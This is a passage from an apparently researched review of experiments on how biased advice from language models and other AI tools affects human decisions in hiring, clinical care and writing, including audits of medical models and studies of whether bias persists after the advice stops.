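A German-language experiment found more resistance to biased advice. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) asked 260 people, most with no experience in personnel management, to review applicants for two technology jobs. Each applicant had a photograph, a short career history and a score that supposedly came from an algorithm. For half the participants, applicants with Turkish names scored ten points lower than equally qualified Germans. Participants could change any score.

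People who saw the biased scores changed them more than people who saw the fair scores, and on average their changes raised the Turkish applicants' scores and lowered the Germans'. The difference in the amount of correction was small, however, and some people made changes in the other direction. When asked directly, 41% of those who had seen the biased scores said the algorithm favoured Germans. About 12% of those who had seen the fair scores said the same, so some of the 41% may have been guessing.

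The format may explain why these participants resisted more than the ones in the American experiment. People can easily adjust a score by a few points, while a choice of three forces them to follow a tick or reject it. The German and Turkish applicants also appeared on the same page, with nearly identical careers and visibly different scores. Because everyone received scores, the experiment didn't measure the gap when people decide alone, so it can't show whether the scores reinforced an existing bias or introduced a new one.

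Participants with more negative feelings about Turkish people were somewhat less likely to notice the bias, but these feelings explained only about 5% of the variation in who noticed it. If these participants also correct for the bias less, this unequal reliance on the advice would make real gaps wider than the simple rule predicts.

### Evidence from working recruiters

There seems to be no published experiment that randomly gives working recruiters advice from a live chat model and measures the resulting gap between groups. The closest 2026 study, Kaya and Bogers's *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there search a database of CVs and contact people who might suit a job. Before they start, a program that matches CVs to advertisements recommends 100 candidates, and recruiters can use or ignore these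 recommendations. Names, photographs and gender are hidden.

Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women in the database were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates. The ratio was 0.70 for the program's top recommendations, 0.81 for recruiters who ignored the recommendations, and 0.85 for recruiters who looked at them. Since 0.85 is higher than any weighted average of 0.70 and 0.81, Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of recruiter and program is "more than the sum of its parts".

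The jobs themselves may explain much of the improvement. Recruiters decided when to consult the program, often based on the industry and the difficulty of the vacancy. The program's own top picks scored 0.71 on the jobs where recruiters consulted it and, given the overall average, must have scored about 0.68 on the others. Its recommendations were therefore already more balanced on the jobs where recruiters consulted it, by nearly as much as the 0.04 difference between the two groups of recruiters. The measure also covers everyone in the database, including people who weren't qualified for the job.

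A comparison within the same jobs is more convincing. Where recruiters looked at the list, the people they contacted from it scored 0.79, while the program's top picks scored 0.71. The recruiters were not copying the program, and their review narrowed its gap. They couldn't have done this by looking at names, so they may have been correcting poor matches that happened to favour men.

Professionals don't always pay such close attention. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI tool, apparently because a very good one encouraged them to stop checking.

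Bursell and Roumbanis (2024), in *After the algorithms*, found that diversity fell at a large Swedish food retailer after it started using an algorithm to screen applicants. The company scored applicants with questionnaires and tests, then gave managers a list of the qualified ones, according to Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*. Bursell and Roumbanis attribute the fall mainly to how managers and the algorithm interacted, rather than to a biased algorithm, so an audit of the algorithm alone could have missed the problem.

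### What this means for rules that rely on human review

Many employers and regulators treat a human decision-maker as a safeguard. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review, and note that systems with a person involved often receive less scrutiny than fully automated ones. If reviewers rely on advice as heavily as the participants did, an employer could meet a requirement for human review while the model's bias passed almost unchanged into the shortlist.

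Telling reviewers to watch for bias is unlikely to be enough, because they see too few cases to detect it. Suppose a tool favours the White candidate in 74% of close comparisons, as the moderate advice for high-status jobs did. Even a reviewer with a perfect record of the comparisons would need about 30 to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the tool from a fair one, and thousands to detect a gap of two or three points. The EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk and, as Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach note, requires them to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output properly. That transparency may help someone question an odd score, but it won't reveal a pattern spread across hundreds of applicants.

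Employers still have reasons to keep people in the process. The Danish recruiters improved on their program's recommendations, and people can take responsibility for a decision in a way that software can't. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) proposes remedies that include further impact assessments and rules that cover unintentional harm. To be useful here, an assessment would have to test reviewers and the tool together, by comparing decisions made with and without the advice.

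Reducing the tool's bias should also help, since reviewers who follow biased advice will often follow fair advice too. When recommendations were neutral, participants in the American experiment showed almost no gap for high-status jobs. But fair recommendations do not always remove a human preference. Kaya and Bogers mention an earlier study in which lists with equal numbers of men and women reduced gender bias in some professions but not in those where people had strong preferences.

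Any such check needs records of applicants' characteristics, such as gender. In 2021 Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender so that recruiters could not take it into account, and Kaya and Bogers later had to infer gender from first names. Hiding a characteristic from recruiters can be sensible, but an employer who also hides it from auditors cannot tell whether the review is working.

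## Doctors deciding with a language model's advice

Medicine allows a stricter test than résumé screening, because doctors train for the decisions they make and clinical guidelines often define a right answer. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 50 American physicians GPT-4's advice about a patient with chest pain. The physicians' answers improved, and the gap between their answers for a white male patient and a Black female patient barely changed. The advice itself had almost no bias, so this result is weak evidence against the claim that models reinforce bias.

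### One patient, two actors

The physicians took part by video call. Each watched an actor describe feeling tired and short of breath after a morning walk. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, and both actors read from the same script. The physicians also saw a recording of the heart's electrical activity (an ECG), then answered four multiple-choice questions about the patient's risk and treatment. They could look things up, but not with a language model. After each answer, they received GPT-4's advice and could change that answer. They knew that the study was about AI advice, but not that it was also about race and gender.

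| Correct answers | White man | Black woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
| After the advice | 65% | 80% | 15 points |

Goh and colleagues tested whether the improvement differed between the two patients and got a p-value of 0.88. If the improvement were the same for both, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 88% of the time. The result is no sign of a difference, but it doesn't mean there is an 88% probability that none exists.

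The paper concludes that AI can help physicians "while maintaining equitable care across patient demographics". That is generous, because the advice preserved a gap. The physicians did worse with the white man before they saw the advice, and they were still 15 points worse with him afterwards.

Every physician received advice, so the study can't show how much they would have improved by simply thinking again. An earlier study with the same videos, *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* (Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues, 2021), suggests they would have improved little. Some clinicians in that study watched the video three times and answered each time without help. The share who chose the recommended treatment rose by only one percentage point for the man and three for the woman.

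GPT-4 had one advantage over the physicians. It couldn't read images at the time, so Goh and colleagues described the ECG to it in words, and their description mentioned a subtle abnormality that some physicians missed. They doubt that this mattered much, because the patient would have been in the same risk category without the abnormality.

### Why the gap had little reason to widen

On the first two questions, all 50 physicians saw the same prepared text, so the model's advice could not differ by the patient's race or gender. Goh and colleagues had also given GPT-4 the case repeatedly, with and without the patient's race and gender, and its recommendations were the same in substance. Much of the improvement came on the first of these questions, about how urgently to act, which only 12% of physicians answered correctly at first.

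On the other two questions, the physicians chatted freely with GPT-4, so its advice could have varied. But none of the chat excerpts in the paper mentions race or gender. One physician, for example, described "a 65-year-old patient with a history of hypertension". A model can hardly treat patients differently by race without information about their race.

The experiment by Goh and colleagues is more useful as a test of whether doctors rely on advice differently for different groups of patients. In the skin-disease study, primary-care physicians seemed to benefit less from equally good suggestions when the patient had dark skin. Goh and colleagues did not find a similar difference.

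If physicians had relied on the advice equally for both patients, the gap should have narrowed, because those who saw the white man had more mistakes to correct. If GPT-4 had been right on every question and physicians had given its advice a weight of 0.4, accuracy would have risen from 47% to 68% for the man and from 63% to 78% for the woman, shrinking the gap from 16 points to 10. Matching the real figures would require weights of about 0.34 for the man and 0.46 for the woman. Physicians could have used the advice differently for the two patients, or the difference could be noise.

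#### What 25 physicians in each group could miss

How much noise to expect depends on how widely the physicians' improvements varied, and Goh and colleagues don't report this. As an assumption, take a standard deviation of 0.9 questions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in improvement is then

± 2.01 × 0.9 × √(1/25 + 1/25) = ± 0.51 questions out of 4,

or about 13 percentage points either way. The physicians started 0.62 questions apart. With this much uncertainty, the advice could have nearly closed that gap or widened it to about 1.1 questions, and the experiment would not have told the two apart.

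The assumption could be too pessimistic. The p-value implies a standard deviation between about 0.5 and 0.9, depending on how the published averages were rounded. Even at 0.5, the margin is seven points, so the narrowing from 16 points to 10 in the example above could go undetected.

#### The starting gap ran the other way

Centola and colleagues had found the opposite bias. Among their 840 clinicians, 22% initially recommended the guideline treatment for the white man and 14% for the Black woman. Goh and colleagues suggest that their physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching. They also suggest that bias in medical decisions may not be consistent, since other studies have failed to show it convincingly.

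The physicians did better with the Black woman, which makes it hard to tell from their decisions whether advice reinforces a bias against Black women. The design also changed race and gender together, so a bias against Black patients and a bias in favour of women could partly cancel without either being visible in the results.

In the earlier study, advice from people did narrow a gap. Some of the clinicians saw the average risk estimate of four anonymous colleagues before answering again. The share who recommended the guideline treatment for the Black woman rose from 14% to 27%, and the final gap between the two patients was no longer statistically significant. The clinicians were given only an estimate of the patient's risk and still chose the treatment themselves. Whether advice describes a situation or recommends an action also matters in the next experiment.

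### Deliberately biased advice in an emergency

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, recruited 438 clinicians from American and Canadian hospitals and 516 lay people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline. Every call was about a man in a mental-health emergency, and participants had to send him medical help or, if they thought he might turn violent, call the police.

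The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as Caucasian or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Since the emergencies were otherwise identical, any difference in calls to the police was unjustified.

Some participants decided alone. The rest had advice from GPT-2, an early language model, which the researchers had trained either to treat the groups equally or to recommend the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The researchers needed only 2,000 short example sentences to make the biased version. The advice was either an instruction, such as to call for police help, or a description, which only flagged the call for risk of violence. With descriptions, no flag appeared when the model would have recommended medical help.

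The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio above 1 means participants were more likely to call the police for African-American men than for Caucasian men, or for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary didn't mention.

| Advice | Clinicians, race | Clinicians, religion | Lay people, race | Lay people, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
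| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Biased instruction | **1.54** | **1.49** | **1.55** | **1.72** |
| Unbiased description | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Biased description | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the four figures in bold differ significantly from 1. If clinicians called the police for 40 of every 100 Caucasian men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 51 of every 100 African-American men.

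This is introduced bias, as in the résumé experiment, because people deciding alone showed no significant gap. Clinicians were about as susceptible as lay people. Adam and colleagues admit they could have missed a bias among people deciding alone. Their summaries stated race and religion outright, in phrases such as "he is a practicing Muslim", which may have made participants wary. A name or an accent might have produced a different result.

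#### A flag instead of an instruction

The biased description had no detectable effect on the gap. Adam and colleagues recommend descriptive wording to limit the harm from biased models, and it would be very easy to adopt.

A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the two styles of biased advice did differ in their effect on the religious gap. For race, the difference between the styles could be due to chance, particularly among clinicians.

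The effect on reliance is much clearer. Here the odds ratios show how much more likely participants were to call the police when the model's advice pointed that way:

| Model and style | Clinicians | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, instruction | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Unbiased, description | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| Biased, instruction | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Biased, description | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Descriptive flags seem to reduce the harm from bad advice mostly by getting people to pay less attention to the model, even when the model is fair. Lay people showed no significant response to the unbiased flag. A hospital that switched from instructions to flags might therefore also lose some of the benefit of good advice.

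Clinicians may have been more discerning. They followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent and ignored the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest this may be because the biased model recommended calling the police more often overall, which clinicians may have found unreasonable. If so, the flags helped them reject a model that recommended the police too often, but they may not have noticed that it was unfair to Black or Muslim men. They might not reject a biased model that recommended the police at a normal overall rate.

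It is also unclear how the result applies to chatbots, which usually mix description and recommendation in one answer. In *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, Adam suggested to MIT EECS that the effect might carry over to hiring, where noting an applicant's "possible lack of experience" could have less influence than an instruction to reject. The ticks and crosses in the résumé experiment were much closer to instructions than to descriptions.

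### Do medical models have a gap to pass on?

Adam and colleagues had to build their biased model. Researchers have since audited many commercial ones, usually by changing only the patient's social label.

#### Emergency triage

Triage means sorting emergency patients by urgency. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) took the records of 205 real emergency patients, removed any with mostly missing data and made 12 versions of each remaining record, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Seven models then rated all 2,280 versions from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

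Their averages allow a comparison of the same pair of patients as in the chest-pain study. The numbers below are differences in triage levels, and a positive number means that the model gave Black women higher priority than white men with identical symptoms.

| Model | Answering directly | Writing out its reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +0.57 | +0.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.46 | +0.11 |
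| Claude 3 Haiku | +0.45 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.04 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.03 | not tested |
| o3-mini | not applicable | −0.02 |

Three models had a gap of about half a triage level, and the others had almost none. GPT-4o's gap of 0.02 fits what Goh and colleagues found when they checked its predecessor.

White men were the lowest-priority group in only three of the seven models, one of them in a tie, according to Lee and colleagues' own averages, although they write that this was true of all the models. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences by sex, race or the two combined, although the paper describes bias as present in every model. It is fair to call the bias "pervasive" in the other five. All seven models date from early 2025 or before.

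This is the reverse of the disparity that Centola and colleagues found among clinicians. A doctor who tended to undertreat Black women would move towards equal treatment by following Claude 3 Sonnet's advice, unless the doctor relied on it so heavily that the gap reversed. This is still a problem because emergency patients wait in the same queue, so moving one group up for no medical reason makes others wait longer.

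Written reasoning reduced the gap in three of the four models that Lee and colleagues tested with and without it, but it may not always reduce bias. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning did not significantly reduce bias when models had to decide, for example, whether a white or a Black patient was more likely to be "adherent" or "resistant". The triage result is probably the better guide to clinical use, because a forced choice between stereotypes is very different from a decision about treatment.

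#### Referrals for mental health

Some of the largest gaps in medical audits have little to do with race alone. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) used a model to help write 100 cases of digestive complaints, which two senior specialists reviewed. They then gave ten models 34 versions of each case and asked four questions about each version, producing 136,000 answers.

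The clearest differences concerned whether the patient needed a mental-health assessment. The odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high when the patient was labelled as unhoused and Black as when the same case had no label. The corresponding figures were 1.50 for a Black transgender woman, 1.49 for a patient with a low income and 1.48 for an unemployed patient.

A much larger audit by Mahmud Omar and colleagues had similar results, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Nine models produced over 1.7 million answers about 1,000 emergency cases. They recommended mental-health assessments roughly six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes.

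These patterns have persisted in at least one new generation of models. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5's decisions varied with patients' social labels at least as much as GPT-4o's had, and GPT-5 seemed worse on several measures.

Wealth doesn't always help a patient. *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* covers 30,618 choices between two patients for a scarce resource, where both were described as having equal clinical need. The model was less likely to choose patients with high-status occupations in all seven scenarios, and more likely to choose women. It may have treated a good job as a sign that the patient could manage without help. The same patient could therefore be more likely to get a scan but less likely to get a subsidised place on a programme.

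#### 25,380 dental X-ray assessments

Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, audited newer models on images. They gave 705 dental X-rays to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12 versions each: ten combinations of race and sex, one with those fields marked "not stated" and one without the fields. The accompanying case notes never changed. These are some of the statistically significant shifts relative to white patients, on five-point scales:

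| Model | Patients | What changed | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Black | Worse prognosis | 0.055 |
| GPT-5.4 | Hispanic | More invasive treatment | 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Asian | Better prognosis | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black | More invasive treatment | 0.026 |

All of these effects are smaller than 6% of one step on the scale, and they vary by model. For example, GPT-5.4 showed no significant effect of sex on any main outcome, while Claude gave women slightly better prognoses.

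The dentist's choice of model would affect the advice far more than the patient's race would. When given no information about race or sex, Gemini and GPT-5.4 diagnosed impacted teeth in about 85% of the X-rays and usually recommended extraction. Claude diagnosed impacted teeth in 2.6% and recommended root-canal or similar treatment for 97.3%, so at least one of these patterns must be badly wrong.

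The small racial gaps are also less reassuring than they look, because a model that recommends the same treatment for 97% of X-rays has very little room to vary it by race. The gaps might grow or disappear in a model whose recommendations depended more on the individual patient.

### How small is a small effect?

An audit with thousands of answers can detect tiny differences. A statistically significant difference is probably not due to chance, but it may be too small to matter to a patient.

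Saravi and colleagues note that a shift of 0.016 on the treatment scale is far too small for a clinician to notice in an individual recommendation. But the models rated treatments and prognoses in whole numbers, so most patients would see no effect and a few would see a substantial one. An average prognosis shift of 0.055 means something like 55 more patients in every 1,000 moving a full step for the worse than for the better. On the treatment scale, one step can be the difference between a root canal and losing the tooth.

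Odds ratios have the opposite problem, because they can sound large whatever the underlying percentages are. An odds ratio of 1.5 for a mental-health referral could mean a rise from 10% to 14% of patients or from 40% to 50%. Levartovsky and colleagues report only the ratios in their main results, so it is hard to tell how many patients would receive a different recommendation.

The harm also depends on the decision. An unnecessary conversation about mental health does little harm to some patients and may help others, but it becomes dangerous if the doctor then stops looking for a physical cause of the symptoms. A difference of half a triage level could mean a longer wait for a patient with a sprained ankle and much greater harm for a patient with a heart attack.

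### When a difference between groups is good medicine

In the résumé audits, a change of name should never have changed the answer. In medicine, a patient's group can be a good reason to change the advice, because some diseases are more common in some groups. If a 25-year-old woman has severe pain in the lower abdomen, a doctor should consider an ectopic pregnancy, and a model that gave the same advice for a man would be making a mistake.

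Lee and colleagues assumed that triage should not depend on sex or race. They acknowledge that sex in particular could sometimes justify a different decision, but note that the official triage guidelines have no separate rules for different groups. Their assumption is a reasonable default, especially for race, because there is no obvious medical reason why Native Hawaiian women should come two-thirds of a triage level ahead of white men with the same vital signs and complaint, as they did with GPT-4o mini.

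Referrals for unhoused patients are harder to judge. Homelessness often occurs alongside mental illness, so a doctor might reasonably ask these patients more questions. This is a medical form of statistical discrimination. Whether it helps the patient depends on whether the model uses the label "unhoused" in addition to the symptoms or instead of them.

Models can also exaggerate a real difference. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common among Black Americans than white Americans. Lee and colleagues mention a study in which GPT-4, asked to describe a typical case, made the patient Black 97% of the time. A model with this skew might miss the disease in white patients and suspect it too often in Black ones. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* describes a similar problem in three Chinese models, whose invented teaching cases did not match the real mix of patients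 in China.

Swapping labels alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers also need a correct answer for each case to tell whether the label made the advice better or worse. In the chest-pain study, the correct answer was the guideline treatment, which was the same for both patients. The dental audit had no such answers, so Saravi and colleagues describe their results as sensitivity to demographic labels rather than clinical bias.

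### From simulated patients to real ones

Doctors follow bad advice from current chatbots, at least in simulations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. If training doesn't keep doctors from following clinical errors, it seems unlikely to protect them from a bias visible only across many patients.

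Doctors don't always follow good advice, either. Goh and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, even though the model did better alone. A model's bias would presumably have influenced those physicians less, too.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a more realistic experiment, in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses to the doctor. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 75% of assisted consultations and 62% of unassisted ones. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if they could see it and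 39% if they could not. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with doctors sometimes adopting the assistant's mistakes.

All of these experiments used invented patients or actors. In *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, Mount Sinai, the New York institution behind Omar and colleagues' large audit, names tests in hospitals as a next step. Such tests would have to report results separately for each patient group to show anything about bias.

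In real consultations, bias can also enter before the model gives any advice. Goh and colleagues wrote the same case summary for both patients, but in a clinic the doctor usually decides what to tell the model. A doctor who takes a Black woman's chest pain less seriously might leave out a detail or describe the pain as mild. Even an unbiased model would then recommend less urgent care for her, and the doctor would mistake this for independent support for their own judgement.

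## Whether bias remains after the advice stops

Most of the recruiters and doctors in the experiments so far had the advice in front of them when they decided. Reinforcement could also mean that people who have worked with a biased model remain more biased when they later decide alone. If so, an employer that withdrew a biased tool could not assume that its recruiters would go back to deciding as they did before.

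To test whether bias remains, researchers measure the gap when people decide alone, again while they receive advice, and again after the advice stops. Suppose the gap is 10 points at first and 20 with advice. If it falls back to 10 afterwards, people were only following the advice, but if it falls to 14, four of the ten extra points have remained. The experiment also needs a comparison group that never sees the advice, because people's answers can change with practice alone.

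### A classifier that enlarged a small human bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, began with a task that did not involve social groups:

1. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were of each kind, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time.
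2. The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers. It answered "more sad" for 65.3% of new sets.
3. Another 50 people judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time.
4. The same people judged 300 more sets. Each time they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's and could then change theirs. Their initial answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first 50 sets and 61.4% in the last 50.

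By the end, people had moved about three-quarters of the way from their starting rate to the classifier's. They gave these answers before they saw the classifier's answer for that set, so they weren't copying it.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at three points. When they used random answers, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. Random answers contain no other pattern to learn, so a program is right most often if it always gives the more common answer.

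Glickman and Sharot describe the result as an increase in people's initial bias. But the people in the third step had no overall bias left, because practice had removed a slight early lean towards "more sad". The result is therefore closer to introduced bias than to reinforcement. People were also still receiving advice. They answered between one piece of advice and the next, and may have been anticipating the classifier's answer. Glickman and Sharot say further research must establish how long the effect lasts.

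#### Human partners and an accurate algorithm

Other participants did the same task with answers from people, or with a false label on their partner:

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 6.4 points |
| Classifier | A person | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 2.5 points |
| People | A person | 0.9 points (not significant) |

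The human partners answered "more sad" only about 55% of the time, so participants had less bias to pick up from them. The partner's label also mattered, especially when the partner disagreed. Participants then changed their answer about 32% of the time if they thought the partner was an AI, and 11% to 17% of the time if they thought it was a person.

People can also learn to judge more accurately from an accurate adviser. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. While they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. When they worked with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, they overestimated by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 when they worked alone. They believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but Glickman and Sharot found that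 the two algorithms had equal influence.

#### Pictures of financial managers

One of their experiments did involve social groups and all three stages, with the image generator Stable Diffusion as the source of advice. Participants repeatedly chose the most likely financial manager from six people: a White, an Asian and a Black man, and a White, an Asian and a Black woman. They then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men, and made the choices again.

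Participants chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. This is better evidence of reinforcement than the face task, because participants already chose White men about twice as often as chance would predict. However, they may have treated the pictures as information about who works in finance. The experiment didn't test whether they also became less willing to hire a Black woman.

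### Repeating a system's mistakes after it has gone

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) removed the advice completely. Their participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of dark and light cells. Some learned that a majority of dark cells meant the disease, and others learned the reverse. The rule was easy to apply, and people working alone made few mistakes.

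The advice came from a simulated AI whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance. In the first two experiments, it was correct on 50 of 60 samples but always wrong on one type, which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Participants later judged more samples without the advice.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) repeated the test with some changes, including a comparison group that never received advice. Some participants also read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the type of sample that the advice always got wrong.

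| Experiment | With advice | Alone afterwards | People who had not had advice | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% | 43% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% | 87% |
| 2026, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% | 62% |
| 2026, with warning | 32% | 15% | 6% | 35% |

The last column is calculated as

(alone afterwards − no advice) ÷ (with advice − no advice).

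People also made the errors on new samples. In the second 2023 experiment, when dark and light cells were equally common and neither answer was right, people who had received advice chose the answer that matched its bias 58% of the time, versus 43% for the comparison group. About 81% of participants in the third experiment said they had detected mistakes in the advice, but noticing them didn't reliably protect people from the bias.

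The evidence that a warning helps is mixed. In the 2026 experiment shown here, people who had read the warning made fewer errors afterwards than those who had not (15% against 24%), but the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, people who had read the warning also made fewer errors, and the difference was significant.

These experiments are strong evidence that people can carry a system's errors into their own work, at least for a few minutes. But the errors concerned coloured cells, and people may have firmer views about social groups than about an invented disease. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. This suggests the effect isn't confined to artificial tasks, though a case study is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment.

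### Gender bias in writing with a language model

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's bias passes into what people write. They asked 123 students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate. The graduate's biography came in a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, and others used Llama 3.3 70B, which had hidden instructions to either avoid or follow gender stereotypes.

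A classifier then counted the sentences in each essay that described independent, goal-directed behaviour rather than warmth or cooperation. The gap is the share of such sentences in essays about men minus the share in essays about women. The effect size, d, is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Assistant | Gap in the model's own essays | Gap in students' essays | d | Essays recommending a stereotyped job |
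|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 0.117 | 0.66 | 45% |
| Neutral | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 39% |
| Biased | 0.343 | 0.242 | 1.51 | 71% |

The reliance rule predicts this pattern. Students already had a gap, which was wider when they used a model more biased than they were and narrower when they used a less biased one. The change came mostly from the essays about women, where the share of goal-directed sentences was 63% without an assistant and 48% with the biased one. When asked afterwards, none of the 42 students who used the biased model reported noticing anything unusual.

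The evidence that the biased assistant widened the students' own gap is weaker than it looks in the table, because there were only about 20 essays for each gender in each condition. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the difference between 0.117 and 0.242. The evidence for stereotyped jobs is stronger, with a p-value of 0.024. The researchers also instructed the model to be biased, so the study doesn't show how much an ordinary chatbot would affect such essays.

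#### Why an earlier study found no transfer

The results had looked more reassuring in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (Wambsganss, Su and colleagues, 2023), a study of 231 students who wrote business plan reviews in German. Some students received suggestions from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and their reviews showed no more gender bias than those of students who wrote without a language model.

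But the suggestions themselves had no measurable gender bias, which Hossain and colleagues think explains the null result. This was true even of GPT-2's suggestions, although the model's internal representations linked men's names with careers much more strongly than women's. The task also gave students little reason to mention gender, since the business plan they reviewed was about ski instruction. The German study is good evidence that a biased model can give unbiased help with some tasks, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the help is biased.

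#### Opinions after the writing is finished

The student essays show the effect of advice while people still have it. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) does the same in four experiments with 782 people. Participants chose character traits to describe strangers in photographs, first alone and then with advice. Stereotyped advice strengthened their gender stereotypes, and advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed them. In two of the experiments, the advice consisted of descriptions that GPT-3.5 wrote around traits the researchers had chosen. Participants did not repeat the task after the advice stopped.

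*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while a language model suggested how to complete their sentences. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* in Science News. A survey after the task found that participants' opinions had moved towards the model's position. This is the most direct evidence that a language model's influence can outlast its suggestions, but participants may have wanted their survey answers to match what they had just written, and the survey measured opinions on issues rather than gaps between social groups.

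### Minutes, not months

| Study | Source of the advice | Social groups compared? | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot, faces | Image classifier | No | Between pieces of advice |
| Glickman and Sharot, managers | Image generator | Yes | After the pictures, same experiment |
| Vicente and Matute, 2023 | Simulated AI | No | After the advice, same experiment |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026 | Simulated AI | No | After the advice, in sessions of about 13 minutes |
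| Allan and colleagues | Preset traits or GPT-3.5 descriptions | Yes | With advice |
| Hossain and colleagues | Llama 3.3 | Yes | With advice |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Language model | No | Survey after the writing task |

None of these studies measured a gap between social groups after people stopped receiving a language model's advice. No published experiment seems to have measured such a gap days or weeks later. The study of news discussions described earlier followed people for a month, much longer than these studies, but it measured accuracy, not bias.

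The effect could fade within an hour. It could also grow, since a recruiter might see a model's advice thousands of times, while Vicente and Matute's participants saw it 40 or 60 times.

### What a loop between people and models would need

If the change in people does last, it could reach later models through their training data, completing what Marin-Llobet and colleagues call a "vicious loop". Whether such a loop would make bias grow depends on two numbers. Suppose a model trained on people's decisions has a gap a times as large as theirs, and that after using it, people permanently move a fraction k of the way from their own gap to the model's. Then

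next unassisted gap = current unassisted gap × [1 + k(a − 1)].

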